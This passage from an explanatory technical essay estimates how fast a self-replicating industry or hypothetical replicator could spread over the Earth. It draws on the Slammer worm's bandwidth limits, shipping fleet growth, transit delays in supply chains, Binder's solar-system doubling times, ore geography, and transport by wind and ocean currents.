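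Most industries would get some inputs locally and some from far away. If only a share s of the tonnage comes from the central hub, the industry can spread 1/s times as far before transport from the hub takes up as much capital as the factories. For a share of 5%, this distance, R*, grows from 1,500 to 30,000 kilometres, which is farther than the far side of the Earth. An estimate should therefore start with where the heaviest inputs will come from. A colony can import all of its computer chips with little effect on haulage, but not all of its iron ore.

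### How the Slammer worm ran out of bandwidth

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a computer worm that began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet. An infected computer sent such packets to random Internet addresses as fast as it could, and any vulnerable computer that received one became infected and did the same. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic records, including those of an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received.

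In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. We can roughly check this against the team's other figures. Each copy sent about 4,000 packets a second, and at least 75,000 of the Internet's 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable computers. At that rate, a copy would find a new victim every 14 seconds, and infections would double every 10 seconds. The true doubling time should be somewhat shorter, because 75,000 is a minimum.

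About three minutes after the start, the worm's packets reached a peak of 55 million a second across the Internet. Growth slowed because large parts of the network had no bandwidth left. At the early sending rate, only about 14,000 copies would have produced that much traffic, and a single copy would have multiplied to that number in just under 14 doublings, or two minutes. If all 75,000 infected computers had kept up the early rate, they would have sent 300 million packets a second, more than five times the peak.

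The shape of the curve is good evidence that bandwidth was the limit. A worm that only runs out of victims slows down gradually, as more of its packets reach computers that are already infected or immune. Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the rate of incoming packets in one set of records fitted the model of such a worm extremely well up to a certain point, then abruptly levelled out. They attribute the change to saturated links and to networks that shut down under the load. Defensive measures can't explain it, because sites began to block the packets only after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable computer. The exact time of the change is uncertain because the Wisconsin record, the most accurate one, has a gap that begins 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

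Once the total levelled off at 55 million packets a second, each vulnerable computer not yet infected had about a 1.3% chance per second of receiving the worm. More copies could not raise this chance, since they only took bandwidth from existing ones. But at that rate, the worm needed only about three minutes to reach 90% of the remaining vulnerable computers, however many there were. This fits the team's finding that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes of its release.

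Saturation limited Slammer more than it would limit the industry in the hub example. That industry can build more trucks, so its transport system grows, although too slowly to keep growth exponential. Slammer could not expand the network it used. A replicator that relies on someone else's transport system stops growing exponentially when the system is full, and can then add at most a fixed number of copies in a given time.

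### How fast fleets and ports would have to grow

An industry that spreads overseas would probably start by using existing ships and ports. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, publishes figures on them every year.

Ships carried 12.3 billion tonnes of cargo in 2025, 1.9% more than the year before, according to Arab News' *UNCTAD forecasts zero maritime trade growth in 2026 as shipping disruptions mount* (2026). UNCTAD expects no growth in 2026 because of disruption to major routes and uncertainty over trade (*Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions*, 2026).

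UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) gives the latest total for haulage, 66,781 billion ton-miles in 2024. These are metric tons and nautical miles, so the total is about 124 trillion tonne-kilometres. Haulage grew by 5.9% that year while tonnage grew by only 2.2%, mainly because ships took longer routes to avoid the Red Sea.

Schuler (2026), in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption*, reports that the world had 115,655 merchant ships at the start of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2.53 billion deadweight tons. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) uses deadweight tons to measure a ship's cargo capacity. The fleet's capacity grew by 3.5% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in about 20 years.

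For 2024, the 2025 review gives 12.72 billion tonnes, whereas the newer figures imply about 12.1 billion. The two series evidently count cargo differently, so an estimator shouldn't combine them. Dividing the 2025 review's haulage by its tonnage gives a mean haul of 5,250 nautical miles, or 9,700 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the mean haul at sea can't lengthen much further. If the industry's trade looks like today's, its haulage at sea will grow in proportion to N, and the fleet will have to double each time the industry does.

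A new industry that needs a thousandth of the world's shipping today and doubles every year would need as many ships as the present fleet after ten years. To double again in the following year, it would have to add another 2.53 billion deadweight tons, about 30 times what the world's fleet gained in 2025. Schuler puts the ships now on order at 19% of the existing fleet by gross tonnage, a measure of size. Together, they would supply three months of growth at that rate.

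Using the existing ships better would help for a while. Each year, the fleet does as much work as it would if every ship sailed about 50,000 kilometres fully loaded. A ship that sailed fully loaded at 14 knots all year would cover 227,000 kilometres. If every ship did this, haulage would be 4.5 times as large, enough for just over two doublings. The real gain would be smaller, because ships need time in port, and tankers and ore carriers often return empty.

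The number of ships also depends on when the shipyards start to expand. Suppose the yards add capacity at their 2025 pace until the industry has filled the fleet, and only then begin to double their output every year. The fleet's first doubling takes 4.4 years instead of one, and the fleet stays about four years behind from then on. If the yards had begun doubling when the industry did, ten years earlier, they would have built 50 times the present fleet by the time the industry filled it. Shipyards therefore have to start expanding several years before anyone needs the ships.

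Ports have to double as well, but their work depends on tonnage, not distance. They load each tonne once and unload it once, which currently adds up to about 25 billion tonnes of handling a year. Buying ore from a nearer country reduces the number of ships needed, but not the number of berths.

The fleet's value gives a rough check on whether shipping costs could make growth quadratic. Schuler reports an estimated value of $1.74 trillion, which is 1.4 cents' worth of ship for each tonne-kilometre carried in a year. If every $1,000 of factory equipment needed one tonne of shipped materials a year, it would also need about $140 worth of ships at the present mean haul. The ships would be worth as much as the equipment only if the mean haul were around 70,000 kilometres, which is impossible on Earth.

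Hub supply by sea is therefore unlikely to end exponential growth by itself. But new ships would cost more than this estimate, because the average ship in the fleet is 22 years old, and the estimate leaves out ports. The result also depends on how much material the equipment needs. If $1,000 of equipment needs ten tonnes a year, the ships are worth as much as the equipment at a mean haul of 7,000 kilometres, which is shorter than the present mean. The same check on land should include the cost of roads.

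### Transit delay lengthens the doubling time

Slammer's predecessor Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers in 2001, spread slowly because it had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a reply or a timeout. It could make many attempts at once, but most of the time each took was spent waiting. Moore and colleagues put its doubling time at about 37 minutes, roughly 260 times as long as Slammer's. This delay slowed Code Red from the start, but its growth was still exponential until it began to run out of computers to infect.

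The payback time, P, is how long a productive system needs to produce what it took to build it. If the industry reinvests everything and new equipment starts work at once, its growth rate is 1/P and its doubling time is 0.693P. Now suppose that everything it invests spends a time τ on the way before it produces anything. The equipment that starts work today comes from what the industry produced τ ago, when it was smaller. If the industry grows at rate λ, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−λτ). Growth therefore satisfies λ = exp(−λτ)/P, or

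λP·exp(λτ) = 1

The growth rate λ appears twice in the equation, so the estimator has to find it by trial and error or with a computer. The doubling time is then 0.693/λ. The table gives the result for four industries.

| Doubling time without delay | With a 3-day delay | With a 10-day delay | With a 30-day delay | With a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 367 days | 372 days | 385 days | 423 days |
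| 90 days | 92 days | 97 days | 109 days | 140 days |
| 30 days | 32 days | 36 days | 47 days | 72 days |
| 10 days | 12 days | 16 days | 24 days | 43 days |

When the delay is short compared with the payback time, each day of delay adds about 0.7 days to the doubling time. For longer delays, this rule overestimates the doubling time. With a 30-day delay, it gives 31 days for the last industry, but the correct figure is 24. The rule overestimates because delay slows growth, so each further day of waiting forgoes less growth.

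At any moment, a share 1 − exp(−λτ) of the industry's equipment and materials is in transit and producing nothing. With a 30-day delay, this share is 5% for an industry that would double in 365 days without the delay, and 58% for one that would double in 10 days.

A ship at 14 knots takes about 16 days to cover the current average haul of 9,700 kilometres. If ore sails that far to a steelworks and the steel sails as far again to a factory, the two voyages take about a month, not counting time in port. This delay is tolerable for an industry that doubles yearly, but if an industry could double in ten days, moving the steelworks to shorten the voyages would be better.

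The delay in the equation is an average over all inputs, weighted by what each took to produce. A month's delay to a chip shipment matters little if chips are a hundredth of the total, unless a finished factory stands idle until they arrive, in which case the delay applies to the whole factory. When builders use materials evenly over a construction period, the first materials wait the whole period and the last hardly wait at all, so the effective delay is about half the period.

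### A solar power system that reproduces in weeks

Binder, who estimated growth rates for industry with free labour, also analysed these delays in 2026 for a much faster system. He asked how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy to build another, if its designers cared only about fast reproduction.

Binder designed each part to last one year and to weigh as little as possible. The panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre, and robots roll them out and staple them to the ground. The rest of the system consists of cables, voltage converters, power lines and, in some versions, iron-air batteries to supply power at night. He multiplied the mass of each part by the energy industry now uses to make a kilogram of it. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it.

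That figure leaves out the factories that make the parts. Over its whole life, a smelter processes so much metal that the energy used to build the smelter hardly counts. But in an industry that doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have processed little. The average age of the equipment is 1/λ, so the faster the growth, the more energy each panel has to repay for the factories behind it. Binder's condition for growth is

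λ(P + λB) = 1

where P is the 10.4 days and B stands for the factories. To find B, he went through 36 production steps. For each step, he multiplied its contribution to the payback time by the time its plant must run before the energy passing through equals the energy that built it. The total is 154 when time is in days. Solving the equation gives a doubling time of 13 days, compared with 7 if the factories cost nothing.

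Binder then included delay as described above, multiplying each amount of energy by exp(λτ), where τ is the time between the industry committing that energy and the first power output. The time needed for smelting, assembly and building the factories raises the doubling time from 13 days to 16, even if all the plants stand side by side. For factories farther apart, he added an equal delay to every transport link to cover loading, storage and handling as well as travel. Energy passes through two to three links between the mine and the finished solar field, so a delay of 12 days per link adds up to 24 to 36 days.

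Binder calculated the shortest possible doubling time for four designs, with and without batteries and with power lines of either 1,000 kilometres or almost no length. It stays between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days' delay on every link. The times near ten days are for designs that use their power on the spot and have little or no transport delay. For the design with batteries and long power lines, the delay equation gives a similar answer to Binder's fuller calculation, with a total delay of 30 days raising the doubling time from 13 days to 28.

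These figures depend on several things that don't exist yet. The calculation assumes abundant robot labour and factories that pass parts along as soon as they are ready. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, in which two thin layers absorb different parts of sunlight, and which no one yet makes on a large commercial scale. One catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has been shown to work only for hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to size the lightest plant for each step and estimate its construction time, but no one has built such plants.

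The transport assumption looks especially optimistic. Binder's delivery fleet runs around the clock, and in 38 days the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. The comparable figure for today's trucking industry is 732 days, 19 times as long. But delivery accounts for a small part of the total, so changing that figure alone to 732 days in his equation raises the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Binder gets 32 days when he uses present-day amounts of equipment for all the factories. His conclusion that the system could double in weeks therefore doesn't depend on the transport assumption.

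Binder's calculation covers only the energy sector, so it sets a lower limit on the doubling time of a whole industry. He estimates that an industry built with present methods needs at least half a year to double. He expects mining and smelting to keep up with the growth of solar power but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains. If the robots that lay the panels can double only every six months, they will soon limit how fast the solar fields can grow.

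## Weigh distant rich deposits against poor local ones

If new mines can open wherever an industry spreads, haulage grows no faster than the industry. Local mining is realistic for iron, which most regions have, but copper and nickel ores are found in a limited number of districts. A factory far from those districts has to import the metal, extract it from much poorer rock, or use a substitute.

### Where the ores lie

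Aluminium makes up 8.0% of the continental crust by weight and iron 5.8%, according to Skinner's *Earth resources* (1979). Both form common minerals in many kinds of rock. Copper, lead, tin and many other industrial metals each make up less than 0.01% of the crust, and they form ore only where unusual chemical conditions have concentrated them.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates each country's output every year, most recently in its *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The table uses the chapters on five metals: Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), Stewart's *Nickel* (2026), Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026), Tuck's *Iron Ore* (2026) and the USGS (2026) chapter on aluminium. In the table, "Congo" means the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

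| Product | Leading countries in 2025 | Share of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Mined copper | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12% | 49% |
| Mined nickel | Indonesia 67%, Philippines 7%, Russia 5% | 79% |
| Mined cobalt | Congo 73%, Indonesia 14%, Russia 2% | 90% |
| Iron ore | Australia 38%, Brazil 16%, India 12% | 66% |
| Smelted aluminium | China 61%, India 6%, Russia 5% | 72% |

These shares are a poor guide to where the ore is. Iron ore output is more concentrated than copper output, yet companies mine iron ore in about 50 countries, according to USGS's *Iron Ore Statistics and Information*. Tuck puts the world's iron ore resources at more than 900 billion tonnes, or about 350 years of present output. Policy also affects these shares. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and S&P Global (2026) attributes the country's rise as a nickel producer to the investment in local processing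 that followed, most of it Chinese.

Much of the world's copper already travels a long way before it becomes metal. China mines 8% of the world total but refines 48%, and Japan refines 1.4 million tonnes a year, although Flanagan lists no Japanese mine output. USGS's *Global Maps of Critical Mineral Production in 2023* reports the same split for other minerals, with most of the leading mining countries doing a smaller share of the processing than of the mining.

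An industry that could open mines anywhere might need only shorter hauls than today's. Skinner argues that continent-sized pieces of crust hold roughly equal mineral wealth, and that countries look poor in minerals mainly because they have already dug up their best deposits. Present copper reserves are consistent with this, since Chile, Australia, Congo, China, Poland and the United States each have more than 30 million tonnes. The average site would be about 2,700 kilometres from the nearest copper district if there were ten evenly spaced districts, and about 850 kilometres if there were a hundred.

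### When a long haul is worth it

An industry should haul a material as long as moving it costs less than the extra work of using the poorer material nearby. Measured in energy, the condition is

m × c × d < E_local − E_distant

Here d is the distance, c is the energy needed to move one kilogram one kilometre, and m is the kilograms moved per kilogram of usable material. The two E's are the energies needed to make a kilogram of usable material from the local source and from the distant one.

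Binder takes his transport energies from the materials engineer Michael Ashby. A bulk carrier uses 0.11 megajoules (MJ) per tonne-kilometre, an electric train 0.22, a 40-tonne truck 0.82 and a long-haul aircraft 6.5. Moving a kilogram 20,000 kilometres by bulk carrier, to the far side of the Earth, therefore takes 2.2 MJ. The table compares this with Binder's figures for the energy needed to make each material.

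| Material | Energy to make 1 kg | Shipping 20,000 km, as a share of that | Distance at which a truck uses as much energy as making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 MJ | 3% | 93,000 km |
| Copper | 37 MJ | 6% | 45,000 km |
| Steel | 13 MJ | 17% | 16,000 km |
| Concrete | 0.8 MJ | 275% | 980 km |

Concrete should clearly come from nearby, since shipping it around the world takes nearly three times as much energy as making it. For the metals, these percentages show that a long haul adds relatively little energy, but whether the haul is worthwhile depends on the local alternative.

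Mining copper from local ore usually takes a lot of energy. Most of it goes into digging, crushing and sorting rock, and halving the grade (the share of metal in the ore) doubles the amount of rock. Plus Mining's *What are the 10 largest copper mines in the world?* (2026) gives an average grade of 0.60% for Chile's mines and 2.82% for Kamoa-Kakula, a new deposit in Congo. By Skinner's energy figures for open pits, mining and concentrating a kilogram of copper takes about 90 MJ at the Chilean grade and 19 MJ at the Congolese one. The difference of about 70 MJ is over 30 times the energy needed to ship a kilogram on the longest possible voyage.

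Skinner's energy figures use data from 1974, and his total for typical ore is about three times the 37 MJ in Binder's table. Even a third of the energy difference between poor and rich ore would be ten times what the voyage needs. With either set of figures, local copper ore becomes the worse choice before its grade is 10% below that of the distant ore. But a rich deposit holds a limited amount of metal and mining there can expand only so fast, so a growing industry soon needs the poorer ores as well.

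The calculation assumes the ship carries metal. A tonne of copper comes from about 180 tonnes of 0.7% ore, if the mill recovers 80% of the metal. Shipping that ore 20,000 kilometres would take about 390 MJ per kilogram of copper, ten times Binder's figure for the energy needed to make the copper. Mills therefore need to be beside the mine. They turn the ore into a concentrate with up to 30% copper, and shipping this the same distance takes about 7 MJ per kilogram of copper.

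The opposite is true of iron. Binder puts the energy needed to produce iron ore concentrate at only 0.15 MJ per kilogram. From Tuck's reserve figures, Australian ore averages 46% iron and Chinese ore 18%, so a kilogram of iron takes 2.6 times as much Chinese ore as Australian. If 0.15 MJ is right for the Australian ore, the Chinese ore takes about 0.24 MJ more per kilogram of concentrate. That much energy would move a kilogram about 2,200 kilometres by sea or 290 by truck. By energy alone, a steelworks farther than that from the rich ore should use poor local ore.

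Chinese steelmakers nevertheless import a lot of Australian ore over longer distances, which shows that the energy rule leaves a lot out. Poor ores need finer grinding, more equipment and more land, and some must be pressed into pellets before going into a furnace. Still, steelmakers import this much because of price, and an industry short of ships could make its steel from local ore with only a modest loss.

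A voyage of that length also takes about 32 days. By the delay equation, this delay makes a material about 6% more expensive for an industry that doubles yearly, but twice as expensive for one that doubles monthly.

### Why common rock is no substitute for copper ore

A mill can concentrate ordinary copper ore because the copper sits in separate grains, usually of a sulphide mineral. Once crushers have broken the rock, the mill can separate these grains from the worthless ones by density or surface properties. Only a small part of the rock then needs smelting, the expensive chemical step.

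Copper in common rock occurs as single atoms that replace other metal atoms inside ordinary silicate minerals, particularly a dark mica called biotite, so there are no copper grains to separate. According to Skinner, most elements form their own minerals only at concentrations of around 0.1% or more. Lead, for example, averages 0.001% of the crust, and even in rocks naturally enriched to 20 times that level, it stays dispersed in mica and feldspar.

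To get copper out of biotite, a plant would have to break down the whole mineral chemically. Skinner called the resulting jump in the energy required the mineralogical barrier. The table converts his figures to megajoules.

| Source of copper | Grade | Energy per kg of copper | Compared with typical ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sulphide ore | 0.7% | 120 MJ | 1 |
| Poorest sulphide ore | 0.1% | 580 MJ | 5 times |
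| Silicate rock, if any were this rich | 0.1% | 5,700 MJ | 46 times |
| Silicate rock | 0.01% | 56,000 MJ | 460 times |

Binder cites an estimated jump of 100 to 1,000 times. Skinner's figures give a jump of about 100 times from the poorest sulphide ore and 460 times from typical ore. Only about a factor of ten comes from the harder chemistry, as the two rows at 0.1% show, and the rest comes from the lower grade of common rock.

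The evidence is much better for the barrier's existence than for its height. Geochemists understand well how the size and charge of atoms determine which can replace one another in a crystal. But Skinner had no energy figures for extracting copper from silicates. He started with a 1972 estimate of the energy needed to make alumina, the oxide from which smelters produce aluminium, from a clay with 15.9% aluminium. He then assumed that energy rises in inverse proportion to metal content and extrapolated 50-fold, to biotite with 0.3% copper. He considered the result optimistic because he had assumed that no waste rock covers the deposit and that every step recovers all of the metal.

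Some metals might avoid the barrier. Miners in southern China extract rare earth elements from clays by washing the clays with salt solutions at ordinary temperatures, without crushing or smelting any rock. But the rare earth atoms cling to the mineral surfaces and come off easily, unlike copper atoms locked inside mica. Skinner himself pointed to lumps of manganese oxide on the deep-sea floor, some of which contain up to 1.5% copper. By his method, extracting copper from the richest lumps would take about 420 MJ per kilogram, more than from typical ore but less than from the poorest ore.

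Hauling copper from distant ore would take less energy than extracting it from common rock even if Skinner's estimate for common rock were a hundred times too high. Common rock would then take 560 MJ per kilogram of copper. Mining typical ore on the far side of the Earth and transporting the metal would take about 250 MJ by air or 125 MJ by ship. An industry that uses copper therefore has to bring it from the ore districts, wherever they are, and no plausible shortage of ships would make it worthwhile to mine common rock instead.

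This dependence increases as the industry grows and uses up its nearest and richest deposits. Binder estimates that newly opened ores would average about 0.37% copper if the economy doubled in size, 0.25% at five times its present size and 0.15% at ten times, compared with about 0.5% today. He calculates that covering all land with his solar power system would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper. Flanagan gives 1.5 billion tonnes in identified resources and an estimated 3.5 billion undiscovered, so the industry would reach the barrier at about the time it ran out of land.

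### How aluminium loosens the tie

Most copper is used to carry electricity, and aluminium can replace much of it. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area. The cable weighs only half as much, though, because aluminium is so light. Making half a kilogram of aluminium takes 38 MJ, almost exactly as much as making the kilogram of copper it replaces.

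Most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper, which matters in a robot's arm but hardly in a substation. Flanagan also lists plastics as a substitute for copper in water pipes, and optical fibre in telecommunications. An industry that made all these changes would still need some copper, but much less.

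Switching to aluminium replaces a scarce ore with a more widespread one. Smelters get nearly all of their alumina from bauxite, and USGS (2026) estimates the world's bauxite at 55 to 75 billion tonnes, with 32% in Africa, 23% in Oceania, 21% in South America and the Caribbean, and 18% in Asia. A region without bauxite could use clay, which USGS describes as technically feasible but not competitive. By the estimate Skinner used, getting alumina from clay takes 100 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, more than Binder's figure for the whole process from bauxite. Shipping alumina 20,000 kilometres takes only about 4 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, so importing it would normally be better. If shipping failed to keep up, an industry could still make aluminium from local clay, which takes perhaps two or three times as much energy as using bauxite. It could not manage the same with copper, because extracting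 it from common rock takes hundreds of times as much energy as extracting it from ore.

### Transmit power or generate it on the spot

Power lines can bring electricity from sunnier places, much as ships can bring metal from richer mines. The table shows how the length of the line affects the energy payback time of Binder's minimal solar power system, not counting the factories.

| Length of power line | Payback time with batteries | Payback time without batteries |
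|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.3 days | 1.7 days |
| 100 km | 4.8 days | 2.7 days |
| 500 km | 7.2 days | 6.7 days |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 days | 12.3 days |
| 3,000 km | 28.4 days | 43.1 days |

The material needed for a long power line grows faster than its length. To lose the same share of its power, a line twice as long needs a conductor with twice the cross-section, and so four times as much metal. The towers increase only in proportion to the length. Long lines without batteries need about 2.5 times as much conductor because they have to carry the whole midday peak and then stand idle at night.

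To see when importing power is worthwhile, suppose a site gets half as much sunlight as a desert some distance away. It needs twice as many panels, with their cables and converters, but no more batteries. By Binder's figures for each component, this raises the payback time from 4.3 days to at most 6.6. A line from the desert costs that much at a length of about 400 kilometres. If the desert is farther away than this, generating power locally is better, even in half the sunlight. (This may fail at high latitudes, where winter sunlight drops far below the yearly average and batteries sized for one night can't make up for it.)

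Industries that use a lot of power can also move to sunny places and ship their products. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 54 MJ of electricity, and carrying it 20,000 kilometres by sea takes 4% as much energy. Iceland has no bauxite mines but smelts about 750,000 tonnes of aluminium a year because it has plentiful electricity. A replicating industry could put its smelters in deserts and leave only lighter manufacturing to rely on local power. But this requires more transport, so it makes sense only while ships are easier to build than solar panels.

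### Sort the inputs by where they come from

A small amount of imported metal can account for most of the mean haul, the average distance each tonne travels. Binder's solar design needs 495 million tonnes of iron and 16 million tonnes of copper to supply 18 terawatts. Suppose the iron travels 100 kilometres and the copper 10,000, about the present average for cargo at sea. Copper is only 3% of the tonnage, but it raises the mean haul from 100 kilometres to about 410. If the copper came from the nearest of ten evenly spaced districts, the mean would be about 180 kilometres. If nearby aluminium replaced nine-tenths of the copper, the mean would be about 130 kilometres, even if the remaining copper travelled 10,000. Shipping copper as concentrate would more than triple its contribution to the mean.

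Some metals are easier to avoid using than to transport. Ewing notes that cobalt-free batteries based on iron and phosphorus already have a large share of the Chinese market. Binder's solar panels contain a little caesium, and known reserves would run out at about 100 terawatts, but he expects designs without it to be possible. Nickel is harder to avoid. Stewart lists low-nickel steels for construction, but Binder's batteries use nickel in their electrodes, and covering all land with his system would take over four times the nickel in known resources on land. The sea floor may hold another 4.5 billion tonnes, but it would have to be hauled a long way from the middle of an ocean.

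| Input | Likely choice | Effect on the mean haul |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, stone and sand | Make anywhere | Very heavy, so they keep the mean short |
| Steel | Make almost anywhere, from local ore if ships are scarce | Stays about constant as the industry spreads |
| Solar power | Generate on site or within a few hundred kilometres | None, apart from delivery of the equipment |
| Aluminium | Ship alumina or metal; fall back on local clay | Up to thousands of kilometres, but the industry can shorten it by using more energy |
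| Copper for compact motors and electronics | Ship as metal from ore districts | Small tonnage over thousands of kilometres, which can still raise the mean severalfold |
| Nickel for alloys and electrodes | Ship as metal, later perhaps from the sea floor | Similar to copper, and longer once land deposits run short |
| Copper in cables and pipes | Design out, using aluminium, optical fibre and plastics | Removes most of copper's contribution |
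| Cobalt in batteries, caesium in solar panels | Design out | Removes a very long haul of a small tonnage |

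## Put the estimate together for the whole Earth

Three hypothetical replicators show how the limits combine. The first doubles every year, like an industry with free labour. The second doubles every two weeks, about the pace Binder calculated for a minimal solar power system. The third doubles every hour, which is impossible for a steelworks but slow for *E. coli* in a nutrient-rich broth. Each starts on one square kilometre and must cover the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, which takes log₂(510,000,000), or 28.9, doublings.

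This estimate assumes that the Earth is a smooth sphere with the same materials everywhere, and that vehicles can cross it in any direction. The covering times for these replicators come from the formulas in the earlier sections, not from published estimates, and anyone with better inputs should recompute them. They are minimum times, because growth slows a little before the crossover radius.

### Doubling every year

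If the industry can ship its offspring to any empty site, it covers the Earth in 28.9 doublings of 1 year each, or about 29 years. The frontier has to move faster than a 14-knot cargo ship only over the last 250 kilometres or so before the far side, so ship speed adds less than a day.

Now suppose offspring can settle only at the frontier, and only factories within 100 kilometres of it can supply them.

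1. Growth is exponential until the radius equals the rim width, 100 kilometres. The industry then covers 31,400 square kilometres, which takes 14.9 doublings, or 15 years.
2. From then on the frontier advances at rw, which is 0.693 × 100, or 69 kilometres a year.
3. The far side of the Earth is still 19,900 kilometres away, which takes another 287 years.

The total is about 300 years. (The frontier actually starts at half speed and speeds up again as it closes on the last patch. Each correction is about four years, and they cancel.)

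The two answers differ tenfold, although the factories and ships are the same. Scattering 1,000 seeds after ten years would remove most of that difference, bringing the total to 31 years.

### Doubling every two weeks or every hour

For faster replicators, vehicle speed matters well before the end, so the calculation has two stages. Growth is exponential until the frontier reaches the angle θ at which (v/a) cot(θ/2) equals r, and then the frontier travels the remaining distance at vehicle speed.

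| Step | Two weeks, by ship | One hour, by aircraft | One hour, by ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, r | 0.0495 per day | 0.693 per hour | 0.693 per hour |
| Vehicle speed over Earth's radius, v/a | 0.098 per day | 0.141 per hour | 0.0041 per hour |
| Angle θ at the crossover | 126° | 23° | 0.67° |
| Share of the Earth covered by then | 80% | 4% | 0.0035% |
| Time to reach the crossover | 400 days | 24 hours | 14 hours |
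| Distance left | 6,000 km | 17,500 km | 19,900 km |
| Time to travel it | 10 days | 19 hours | 32 days |
| Total | 410 days | 44 hours | 33 days |

Without a transport limit, the two-week replicator would take 405 days and the hourly one 29 hours. Relying on ships adds only five days for the two-week replicator but makes the hourly one take 27 times as long.

Transit delay slows the two-week replicator far more than limited ship speed does. A doubling time of 14 days corresponds to a payback time of 20.2 days. If everything the replicator invests spends 30 days in transit, the delay equation, λP·exp(λτ) = 1, gives a growth rate of 0.0241 per day and a doubling time of 28.8 days. The 28.9 doublings then take 833 days, and the ships' limited speed adds two or three days. Cutting the delay to 10 days would reduce the total to about 580 days. A designer should therefore shorten the supply chain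 before buying faster ships.

Seeding doesn't help the hourly replicator much if the seeds have to travel by ship. A seed needs 32 days to reach the far side of the Earth, about as long as the frontier takes. Scattering seeds avoids the limit set by a narrow rim, but the seeds still travel only as fast as the vehicles that carry them.

### Carriage by wind and ocean currents

Some replicators might not need vehicles. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considered hypothetical microscopic robots that copy themselves from living matter and drift on the wind. He estimated how long they would take to spread by dividing the square root of the area around each release site by the mean global wind speed, about 10 metres a second. They would cover the Earth in roughly 30 days from one site, 3 days from 100 evenly spaced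 sites and 6 hours from 10,000. The last two figures leave out the time needed to place the robots at the sites.

The calculation assumes that wind blows straight outward from every site, but real winds mostly blow along lines of latitude. Levy's *Regional and Global Transport and Distribution of Trace Species* gives average east-west winds of up to 25 metres a second at high altitude over the middle latitudes, while average north-south winds seldom exceed 1 metre a second. At 25 metres a second, air at 45° latitude circles the Earth in 13 days. In May 2007, dust from a storm in China's Taklimakan Desert rose to between 8 and 10 kilometres and circled the Earth in about the same time.

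Mixing from north to south is much slower. Lecture notes from the University of Mainz (2019) give a few weeks for air to mix around a latitude, two to six months to mix through a hemisphere, and about a year to mix between hemispheres. Levy's simulation gave similar results. Three months after a ten-day release in a belt around the northern middle latitudes, a tracer was fairly evenly mixed through the Northern Hemisphere, but very little had crossed the equator. After a year it was in both hemispheres, though still more concentrated in the north.

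Researchers have checked the crossing time using industrial gases that come mostly from the north and last for years in the air. Holzer and Waugh (2015) found in *Interhemispheric transit-time distributions and path-dependent lifetimes* that air from the northern middle latitudes takes an average of 1.1 years to reach the surface in the southern tropics and 1.4 years to reach the South Pole. Schuck, Degen and colleagues (2024) report in *The interhemispheric gradient of SF6 in the upper troposphere* that other methods give averages of up to 2.6 years. They also cite model results in which air crosses faster from north to south than from south to north.

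The average transit time can overstate how long a replicator takes to spread, because the first few arrivals can multiply while the rest are still on the way. Holzer and Waugh put the spread of transit times at about 1.3 years, as large as the average itself, so a good deal of the air must arrive well before the average and some of it years later. If only a fraction f of the usual number arrives early, local growth makes up the difference in log₂(1/f) doublings. If f is one in a million, that takes 20 doublings, which is less than a day for the hourly replicator and 280 days for the two-week replicator. The hourly replicator therefore spreads about as fast as its earliest copies travel, while the two-week replicator gains little from very rare early arrivals.

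A drifting replicator also has to stay in the air, and air that crosses between hemispheres rises through a belt of heavy tropical rain. Levy concludes that soluble material is quite unlikely to get through, and the rain would probably wash out many small particles too. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a replicator that copies itself hourly and travels on the wind would take several weeks to a few months to spread through its own hemisphere. The other hemisphere could take up to a year, or the replicator might never reach it. Freitas's 30 days is plausible for the first hemisphere but probably too short for the whole Earth.

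Ocean currents are slower still. Jönsson and Watson (2016), in *The timescales of global surface-ocean connectivity*, released 36 million virtual particles into a model of the currents and followed them for 100 years. They divided the sea surface into 11,116 patches, recorded the fastest trip between each pair, and used a shortest-path algorithm to estimate times for pairs that no single particle had connected. The median fastest connection took 5.6 years, and trips between ocean basins typically took 10 to 20 years. They used the fastest times rather than the averages because plankton multiply so quickly that a few individuals are enough to connect two places.

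Radioactive traces from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant reached the US Pacific coast after 3.6 years, close to the model's fastest time of 3.5 years for that route. This supports the model only for a single ocean crossing. The model's longer times depend on chains of shorter trips, some of them very unlikely, which only a replicator could exploit.

A floating industry that drifts on currents can still spread faster than a solid frontier with a narrow rim. Suppose the industry doubles every year, and a single factory drifts for 15 years into an ocean basin that covers a fifth of the Earth. If currents keep scattering its copies, they fill the basin in another 27 years, for a total of about 42. A solid frontier with a 100-kilometre rim would take up to 300 years to fill the same basin.

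### Oceans, mountains and ice

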